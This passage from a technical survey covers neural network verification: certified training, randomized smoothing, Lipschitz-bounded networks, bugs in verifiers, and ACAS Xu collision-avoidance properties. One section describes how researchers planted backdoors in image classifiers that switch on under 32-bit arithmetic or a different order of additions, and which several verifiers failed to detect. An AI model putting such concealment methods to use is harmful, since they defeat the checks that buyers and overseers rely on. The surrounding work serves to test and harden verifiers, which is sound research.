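| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wider CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wider CNN-7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

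At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it is unknown which of the two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust. The wider one has 5.8 points less certified accuracy, but the upper limit on its robust accuracy is two points higher. At 8/255, a perfect verifier would add at most 1.3 points to certified accuracy because few images are undecided, so any larger gain has to come from training.

Challenging Certified Training, the competition benchmark built from these networks, has ten verification problems for each network, 60 in total. The verifier α,β-CROWN had failed to solve 18 of them within 1,000 seconds.

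Giving verifiers more time uses a lot of computation for little gain. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked best. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify instead of using longer time limits to certify a few more images. That would matter even more for a system that has to certify its predictions while running, since it cannot wait 1,000 seconds for each image.

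## Guarantees from random noise and from limited sensitivity

The networks in the training experiments classify images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder, with 150,528 input values per image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. Researchers certify classifiers for such images with two methods that need no bounds on individual neurons. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions for noisy copies of the input. Lipschitz-bounded networks consist of layers that cannot amplify a change in their input.

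### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can start from any classifier, which then serves as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier would choose most often if one added independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every input value. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, but sampling gives a lower limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image as follows:

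1. They run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. They run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count they compute a lower limit p on the true probability of that class. The limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above ½, they certify the ℓ2 radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise the procedure abstains.

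Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Using the lower limit reduces the certified radius only slightly when there are many samples. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the same class, the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. If 900 of 1,000 do, it is about 0.55.

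Certifying a large radius takes many copies. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the true probability could be slightly below 1, and the best lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. This caps the radius at 3.81σ. With 10,000 copies the cap is 3.20σ, and certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000. A classifier that always gives the same answer is robust to any change, but the procedure still certifies it only up to the cap.

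A larger σ raises the cap on the certified radius, but the added noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, the ordinary accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

### In what sense the radius is tight

Sampling provides only p, so the certificate has to hold for the worst-case base classifier with that p. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is a linear classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the boundary lies 0.64 from the image. Moving the image 0.3 towards it lowers the correct class's share of the votes from 90% to 75%, and moving it 0.64 lowers the share to 50%, a tie. For any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same p produces a smoothed classifier whose prediction changes, so no formula that uses only p can certify a larger radius. Two earlier research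 groups had proved smaller radii.

If the true border is nearly flat, the certified radius is nearly exact. In the example network, the border with the wrong class is the straight line x1 = 1.25 for most of the relevant region. With σ = 0.5, the correct class has a probability of 0.9936, which gives a certified radius of 1.245, compared with a true radius of about 1.248 for the smoothed classifier.

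For other classifiers, the same formula can be very loose. Suppose again that σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, but that the wrong answers lie equally far away on two opposite sides of the image. The true radius is 0.82, while the certificate stays at 0.64. If the wrong answers are instead scattered evenly through the space in tiny specks, moving the image does not affect the vote, so the true radius is infinite.

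For real networks, it is harder to measure how loose the radius is. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radii, but their attack maximised the average loss over noisy copies of the input, which is not quite the same as changing the result of the vote. They say that effective attacks on smoothed classifiers were outside the scope of their work.

### From noisy training to diffusion models

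The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificate is useful only if that classifier recognises noisy images. Classifiers trained only on clean images do this badly, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier.

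Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise from a random starting image, and people had already trained good ones for that purpose. With an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method.

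Later work addresses two weaknesses of this approach. A diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so the cleaned image can differ from a real photograph in ways that confuse the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that makes this error especially harmful and trains the classifier on the results. The approach is also slow because the diffusion model has to clean every noisy copy. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to give a photograph and its noisy versions similar internal representations, so that it classifies noisy images in one run.

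### Results on ImageNet

The table shows the share of ImageNet test images that each method classified correctly and certified.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1.0 | ℓ2 radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71% | – | – |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

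A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

The progress since 2019 is real, but the order of the last three rows is uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Lei and colleagues used 500, so their margin is about four points.

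Results also depend on the classifier applied after the denoiser. When Lei and colleagues reran the 2022 method, it certified 61% at radius 0.5 and 41% at 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues got 62% and 54% from it, or 68% and 59% after training the classifier on denoised images. Lei's rerun used a classifier with 81% ordinary accuracy, while *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which follows the 2022 set-up, used one with 88.6%. A method can therefore look about ten points better or worse because of a component unrelated to the certificate.

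The cap on the radius also affects these results. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 56% at a radius of 1.5, with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples. Certification at that radius requires the base classifier to get at most three of the 10,000 noisy copies wrong.

### The barrier for changes to every pixel

A smoothing certificate limits the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of a change, whereas most results in the earlier sections limit the change to each pixel (ℓ∞). An ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ ball only if the whole ball fits inside the certified ℓ2 ball. At a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, each of the d input values changes by ε, so the change has Euclidean length ε√d. A certified radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ radius of ε = R/√d, the conversion that *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) also gives.

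For ImageNet, √d is 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only a third of one brightness level per pixel. Covering four levels takes a radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require σ to be at least 1.6, well above the strongest noise in Cohen's experiments.

The conversion loses less for CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55. Lei and colleagues certified 61.4% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, which covers ε = 2/255. The best CTRAIN network reached 66.04% at the same ε with a deterministic proof. At 8/255, however, the radius must be 1.74, and Lei and colleagues' certified accuracy had already fallen to 39.2% at radius 1.0.

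Even with a few dozen inputs, converting a per-feature limit to a Euclidean distance can give a distance larger than the certified radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths only some of the features that describe network traffic. An attacker who can change each of these by 0.05 can reach a Euclidean distance of 0.19 to 0.26, which implies roughly 14 to 27 features. The certified radii are 0.05 and 0.15, so the guarantee does not cover all the changes this attacker can make.

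Two results from 2020 suggest that changing the kind of noise would not avoid the factor √d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that for a wide class of noise distributions that treat all pixels alike and independently, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise does as well as any generalised Gaussian noise, up to a constant factor. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, show without this restriction that any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness at radius ε for every base classifier must have a typical size that grows at least in proportion to ε√d in 99% of the pixels. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually obscures the image as d grows.

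Both results apply only to guarantees that hold for every base classifier. A method that uses more information about a particular network could avoid these limits, but it would lose the main advantage of smoothing, which is that it works with arbitrarily large and complicated networks.

Higher resolution does not by itself reduce the ℓ∞ size that a certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues consider an image with twice the width and height, and a classifier that first averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels. Averaging halves the noise, so the classifier tolerates twice as much and the certified ℓ2 radius doubles. √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ size covered stays the same.

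*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius that contains the factor 5/√d. For Gaussian noise, the other factor is close to σ√d in high dimension, so the limit stays near 5σ, not far above what sampling allows. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) makes a more informative comparison, noting that the noise moves the image by about σ√d while the certificate covers at most about 4σ. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the noise moves the image by about 194, while the certified radius is at most about 2.

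### Limiting a network's sensitivity

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves. If the margin has Lipschitz constant K, no input change smaller than the margin divided by K can alter the prediction. The exact constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but it is at most the product of its layers' constants.

In the example network, with changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm, moving both inputs by ε can change each weighted sum by 2ε, so the first layer's Lipschitz constant is 2. The constant is 1 for ReLU and 2 for the sum of the two outputs. Their product is 4, which gives a certified radius of 2.5/4 = 0.625. The network's true constant is 2, which gives the exact radius of 1.25. The product gives the same radius as interval propagation because neither method accounts for the fact that h1 and h2 cannot both rise at their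 full rate.

In a deep network, the product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first value and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true combined constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is more than a million.

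With Euclidean distance, the product of the layer constants happens to be exact for the example network. The constants √2, 1 and √2 multiply to 2, the network's true constant, which gives a certified radius of 1.25. The product is exact because the first weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. The first layer therefore stretches every direction equally, including the one that the last layer stretches most. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights for this reason.

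Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build a whole network from parts with a constant of at most 1:

- Orthogonal matrices mix the channels, the separate values that the network stores for each position in the image.
- Shifts by one position, applied to a quarter of the channels, let neighbouring positions exchange information. Hu and colleagues prove that, among filters that act on one channel at a time and wrap around at the edges, only shifts, with or without a change of sign, preserve all distances.
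- The nonlinear function takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.
- A final step summarises each channel by its Euclidean length over all positions.

The main difficulty is training, because an ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix by a small rotation. Computing the rotation exactly takes a matrix exponential, which is slow, but the steps are so small that the first few terms of its series are usually enough. Once per pass through the training data, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

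With this design, Hu and colleagues trained networks of one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, the larger network certified 22.4% of images at radius 1, with an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%. A version trained for smaller changes certified 41.2% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14), with an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%.

At radius 1, the best earlier Lipschitz-bounded network in the paper's comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. The paper claims a three-point improvement at 36/255, but its table also lists an 86-million-parameter network, trained with additional generated images, that reached 40.7%. Size alone therefore did little to improve certified accuracy at the smaller radius. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but increasing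 its depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

These are deterministic certificates for a very large network, which no relaxation method has achieved on ImageNet at these radii. Smoothing still reaches much higher certified accuracy. At radius 1, it reached 37% in 2019 and between 51% and 64% in 2025, with a small chance of error for each image. The two methods are closely related because the noise in smoothing also limits sensitivity. For any base network, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed classifier's probability for each class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

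### Time per decision

A smoothed classifier needs many network runs for each decision. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 images of the usual test set at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, so researchers test on a few hundred. Lei and colleagues used a newer card and 10,000 samples per image. They measured 3 minutes 52 seconds for the diffusion method of 2022, more than 52 minutes for a variant with repeated denoising, and 6 seconds for the smaller of their own two ImageNet networks.

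Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image, which allows only about seven images a second, and their procedure abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000. A control system would need a safe fallback for these abstentions. An attacker may be able to cause them frequently, without ever producing a wrong answer, by making a change slightly smaller than the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

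Some recent methods avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and calibrates it once on other images. Such calibration normally assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, but an attacker can choose images that don't. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how the noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast, and 81% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), compared with 29% for the best earlier method it tested. An approximation gives a lower limit on p only if someone proves that it never overestimates p, so an improvement this large needs independent checking before anyone compares it with sampled certificates.

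A Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one run to give both its answer and a radius.

### What the confidence level means

The usual failure probability of 0.1% applies to each image, so over a million certified decisions, up to a thousand certificates could be wrong on average. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering the failure probability would take many more samples.

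The second part of this argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the network assigns the same class to 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, and σ is 0.5. Lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the certified radius only from 0.63 to 0.62. The cap on the radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, and tripling the number of samples would restore it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the chosen confidence.

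Smoothing needs no assumption about extreme values, unlike PT-LiRPA, the sampling method of Marzari and colleagues. Its only source of error is the random draw of the noise, provided that an attacker cannot predict the noise. A wrong certificate causes harm only if a damaging perturbation occurs at that image. These points do not settle whether a regulator would accept a stated failure rate.

### Which classifier the certificate covers

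A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier's vote, not to the base network. The base network may have an adversarial example very close to an image for which the smoothed classifier has a large certified radius. An engineer who certifies with smoothing but deploys the base network alone to save time therefore has no guarantee. Smoothing also cannot show that a network already in service is robust as it stands.

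The deployed system votes over a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so it differs slightly from the classifier in the theorem, which uses the exact probabilities over all possible noise. The system may abstain, and the probability that it returns a different class from the theorem's classifier is at most the chosen failure rate.

With LipNeXt, the certificate covers the deployed network itself, but the network has to have this special design from the start and is much less accurate. Among the versions aimed at radius 1, LipNeXt classified 41% of undisturbed ImageNet images correctly, compared with 79% for the smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues. The proof also requires every weight matrix to be exactly orthogonal. Training uses 16-bit numbers and a shortened series, so the finished matrices can be only approximately orthogonal, and a strict certificate has to allow for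 that error.

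## Tests of the verifiers themselves

The theorems behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network and the verifier both round their results, and verifiers also contain bugs. A verifier built on a correct theory can therefore still report a false property as proved. Such mistakes are hard to notice because running the network can confirm a counterexample but cannot confirm that none exists.

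### Rounding and the order of additions

Many networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. Beyond 2^24, or 16,777,216, these numbers can no longer represent every whole number, so adding 1 to 2^24 simply returns 2^24. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions. Take

1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24.

From left to right, the computer gets 2, which is correct. If it starts with 2^24, both ones disappear and it gets 0.

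The order of additions used in practice depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together. It can also change from run to run, because parallel hardware combines partial sums as they become available.

Careful verifiers use outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the exact result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity call this theoretical soundness. They call a verifier practically sound if its range contains every result the deployed network can produce. The sum above shows the difference. Adding it from left to right requires no rounding, so the verifier's range contains only 2, but a computer that adds the terms in another order returns 0.

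Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the deployed system may add terms in any order, interval propagation with outward rounding misses a possible result for some sums and some orders. On sums of constants, CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ do essentially the same calculation as interval propagation, so they fail in the same way.

### Two attacks from 2021

Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed networks that caused rounding errors in the mixed-integer solver inside a complete verifier, which then reported far more robustness than the networks had. They could also add such a construction to any network as a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's predictions, without the verifier detecting it. Very small changes to the weights stopped this attack, but the researchers expected that others were possible.

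Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that a complete verifier can wrongly certify a trained network as robust even when nobody has tampered with it. They searched for counterexamples and found images inside the supposedly safe region that the running network misclassified. According to Szász and colleagues, the attack works only if the network and the verifier use different numerical precision.

### Backdoors that depend on the computer

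Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently on different computers. They started with an MNIST classifier trained to be robust at ε = 0.1 and added a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The neuron outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and this switches a backdoor on or off. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at 64 bits and 0.11% at 32 bits.

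In three more networks, the backdoor depends on the order of additions. The researchers ran these networks in eight environments, using PyTorch or Flux, on a CPU or a GPU, with one or ten images at a time. The first network's backdoor was active in five of the eight. With PyTorch on the GPU, this network classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. The second network's backdoor was active in one environment. The third network's backdoor requires a very unusual order of additions and was active in none of them.

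They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 images each. A practically sound verifier should not have proved any image robust. All ten configurations passed on the first order-dependent network and failed on the third and on the precision network. The table shows the results for the second network and for the network that Zombori and colleagues designed.

| Verifier | Where it ran | Second order-dependent network | Network from 2021 |
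|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 64-bit, ordinary processor | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | 64-bit, graphics processor | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN | 32-bit, ordinary processor | missed | not tested |
| β-CROWN | 64-bit, both processors | missed | found |
| GCP-CROWN | 64-bit, ordinary processor | missed | found |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | 64-bit, ordinary processor | found | found |
| RefinePoly | 64-bit, ordinary processor | found | missed |
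| RefineZono | 64-bit, ordinary processor | found | solver error |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. In the second and third order-dependent networks, the backdoor is off in exact arithmetic, so the verifiers were right about the mathematical network and wrong only about some ways of running it. For the third, nobody has yet observed such a run. The precision network is more worrying, because an engineer could easily verify a network at 64 bits and deploy it at 32. The 32-bit run of β-CROWN seems to have been wrong about the mathematical network as well, because its test network had a backdoor that was active at 64 bits, where the added neuron has its exact value of 1.

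Someone has to plant these backdoors, so they matter most to a buyer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. Ordinary networks can also be vulnerable. Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which changing the order of operations alone produced adversarial inputs.

### Questions with known answers

Ordinary bugs are easier to find with test problems whose answers are known in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses networks with hidden counterexamples. Its developers train each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs and to classify almost everything around them correctly and robustly. Gradient attacks seldom find these inputs, so the verifier has to run its proof procedure. Any proof of robustness it reports is wrong, because a counterexample exists. The benchmark has 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples. It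 revealed bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The α,β-CROWN team also proposed a version for the verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 edition, in which every question had a counterexample, so a tool that claimed a proof probably had a bug. But because the correct answer was always the same, the benchmark cannot show whether a tool wrongly rejects robust networks.

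The SAT ReLU benchmark includes cases with and without counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe how Edoardo Manino generated 100 random logic puzzles of the type used in hardness proofs, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and translated each into a network with one hidden layer. The puzzles have between 2 and 100 variables. The network's first output reaches 1 if the inputs solve the puzzle. Its second output is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1, which rules out in-between values. A counterexample therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Because the networks are artificial, they test whether a tool is correct but give little indication of how it would perform on an image classifier.

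ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, includes a check that needs no special benchmark. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the resulting values with the verifier's bounds. A value outside its bounds reveals an error, but the check misses errors that no sample exposes.

### Stress tests with robust networks

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, constructed 225 verification questions for which the correct answer is "robust". In one construction, two neurons receive the inputs γ + t and γ − t, where t depends on the image and γ is a positive constant. These inputs add up to 2γ, so at least one neuron outputs γ or more. The network takes the larger output from each of many such pairs and uses the smallest of these as the score of the correct class. All other scores are zero, so the network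 is robust with a margin of at least γ. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows both outputs to be zero, so it fails to prove this margin.

The researchers ran five verifiers on a server with 32 processor cores and no graphics card, with a limit of 600 seconds per question.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported as not robust | Timeout or no answer | Error or unsupported network |
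|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The eight wrong answers are false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not certify an unsafe network. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerances. Some appeared when ε was set to 99.9% of the network's exact radius, so the nearest adversarial example lay just outside the perturbation set.

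A separate test with non-robust networks uncovered a more dangerous error. In a network with ten classes, a counterexample exists if any of the nine wrong classes can win. One verifier, which the researchers did not name because their paper was under anonymous review, checked each wrong class in turn but returned only the last result. It therefore reported a proof of robustness whenever an earlier class could win but the last could not. The bug, which was unrelated to rounding or the tightness of bounds, occurred only with a particular preprocessing step switched on, and the developers have since fixed it.

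Some answers in this benchmark are more certain than others. For 31 questions, a mixed-integer solver computed the exact radius, and some of them set ε to 99.99% of that radius, so the label is only as reliable as the solver's tolerances. Another 22 questions use polynomial networks. For these, the researchers searched for a nearby class boundary from 50 random starting points and kept the question if they found none, which is strong evidence of robustness but not a proof.

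### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. The other five tools had none. These errors made up about 3.4% of all NeuralSAT's answers, 4.0% of nnenum's and 0.03% of α,β-CROWN's.

A tool receives the same penalty for correctly reporting a violation with an invalid counterexample as for a false proof, so these numbers are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer, David Shriver, explains that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out. On the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, Agate received 46 penalties, and 47 of the properties were violated, so most of its verdicts there were probably right.

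The counts also leave out false proofs that no other tool refuted. SobolBox, for example, received credit for nine proofs on a benchmark of image-generating networks, although the two leading tools proved only eight. About 18% of the questions in the CIFAR-100 benchmark have known adversarial examples, which its designers kept to help reveal such errors. The vision-transformer benchmark has almost no such questions, so its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

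### Counterexamples within a tolerance

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, but this tolerance changes the property being checked. In the two-input example network, suppose ε = 1.24999. The smallest margin is then 0.00002, so the network is robust. If the rules allowed inputs to exceed their limits by 0.0001, a tool could submit x1 = 1.25009, where the margin is negative. The competition could then accept a counterexample to a property that another tool had correctly proved.

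Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within its limits. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, and check the outputs. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and overrules any claimed proof. If they miss a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that reported a proof.

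In the example, x1 = 1.24999 falls into the second category because its margin is only 0.00002. A tool that reports the network as non-robust and one that proves it robust would both get 10 points, although only the second is right. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so a different version of it could classify a borderline counterexample differently.

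### Matching the proof to the deployed network

Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors, but it widens the bounds somewhat, slows computation and is harder to use with fast parallel hardware. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for runs on an ordinary processor, yet they entered it in the 2026 competition on a machine with a graphics card.

The verifier must follow the deployed network's arithmetic for its proof to cover that network as well. Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is practically sound if the deployed system always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order, precision and rounding rule. This rules out any hardware or library that changes the order, and an update to either may invalidate the proof. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest or highest result. Simple rules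 such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find it, and the researchers suspect the problem is NP-hard.

Quantized networks, which many small devices already run, avoid part of this difficulty. They store weights and neuron values as whole numbers with a fixed scale, and whole numbers give the same sum in any order unless they exceed their range. The verifier has to check the quantized network itself, because rounding the weights to eight bits, for example, changes the function far more than ordinary floating-point error does. It must also model the rounding after each layer, which turns smooth lines into step functions. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that bit-exact verification of such networks is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. On the competition's binarised traffic-sign networks, an extreme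 form of quantization, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples but no proofs.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also record a proof of its result for a separate program to check. The checker can be short, compute with exact fractions and omit the verifier's speed optimizations. A bug in the verifier may then lead the checker to reject a proof, but it cannot make the checker accept a false one.

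For the example network at ε = 1, a counterexample needs h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. Branch and bound closed three cases, and the record needs a short argument for each. When both neurons are on, the argument is a list of facts to add up:

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

2·x1 ≤ 2

Together they give h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which contradicts the requirement. The verifier may have searched for a long time to find the right facts and multipliers, but the checker only has to add to confirm the contradiction. It must also check that the cases cover the whole square and that any neuron ranges used in the relaxations are valid.

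Omri Isac and colleagues added this kind of record to Marabou in 2022 and reported little extra running time on collision-avoidance networks. For harder questions, the size of the record becomes a problem. The quadrotor controller proof by Zhou and colleagues involved 1.1 billion subproblems, and a record would need an argument or a place in the tree for each one. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proof records is a long-term goal for the competition. A small checker might also be easier to qualify as a software tool under aviation rules. But it would check a proof about the mathematical network, so the engineer would still have to account for rounding in the deployed one.

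### Tight bounds leave little room for error

Rounding rarely matters when a loose method such as interval propagation proves robustness, because the true margin is usually much larger than the computed bound. A nearly exact method can prove robustness when the true margin is almost zero, and then an error in the sixth decimal place can lead it to certify a false claim. In tests by Szász and colleagues, DeepZ and DeepPoly caught the backdoor in the second order-dependent network, while MIPVerify and β-CROWN, which can decide far more cases, missed it. The researchers think the wider ranges computed by DeepZ and DeepPoly may be one reason, and they regard the success as luck.

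Verification queries with margins near zero also take the longest. Troxell and colleagues placed inputs 0.02 from a known point on the class boundary of polynomial networks and moved the edge of the perturbation set toward that point. With a gap of 0.005, α,β-CROWN proved all five networks robust in about eight seconds each. With a gap of 0.001 it proved four robust, and with a gap of 0.0001 only one within 300 seconds.

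A simple precaution is to accept a proof only if the bound on the margin exceeds the largest plausible rounding error. In the example, requiring a margin of at least 0.0001 reduces the certified radius only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.24995. For a large network, this precaution requires working out how big the rounding error can be, and a guaranteed limit may be much larger than the errors that actually occur.

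The precaution does not work against a planted backdoor. In the third order-dependent network, changing the order of additions can shift one neuron's output from 512 to 0. An engineer could reject networks with suspiciously large weights, but Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can make such a construction harder to spot.

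## Case studies on networks for aircraft, power grids and control

Even a verifier without bugs proves only the property that an engineer writes down. For an image classifier, this is usually stability in a small ball around a photograph. For an aircraft or a power grid, the engineer has to translate a safety requirement into input ranges and output limits, and can leave out part of the requirement in doing so.

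### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advisories originally came from a very large table, which researchers trained 45 neural networks to replace in a more compact form. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

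Guy Katz and colleagues, who tested Reluplex on these networks in 2017, wrote ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 verification problems. Some of these once took days to solve. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 in 2026, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The first property holds for every network, and PyRAT proved it in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, found only 54 of the 139 proofs. Splitting works well here because the networks have only five inputs to split.

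Answering all the verification questions does not show that two aircraft stay apart. One property requires that a network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, but a network that turned the aircraft towards the intruder would satisfy it. Many of the networks violate another property, about a distant, much slower intruder, but this causes a needless turn rather than a collision.

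Each property also covers only one decision. As the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and a different network may give the next advisory. A left turn followed by a right turn can put the aircraft back on a collision course even if each advisory was permissible.

### A whole encounter

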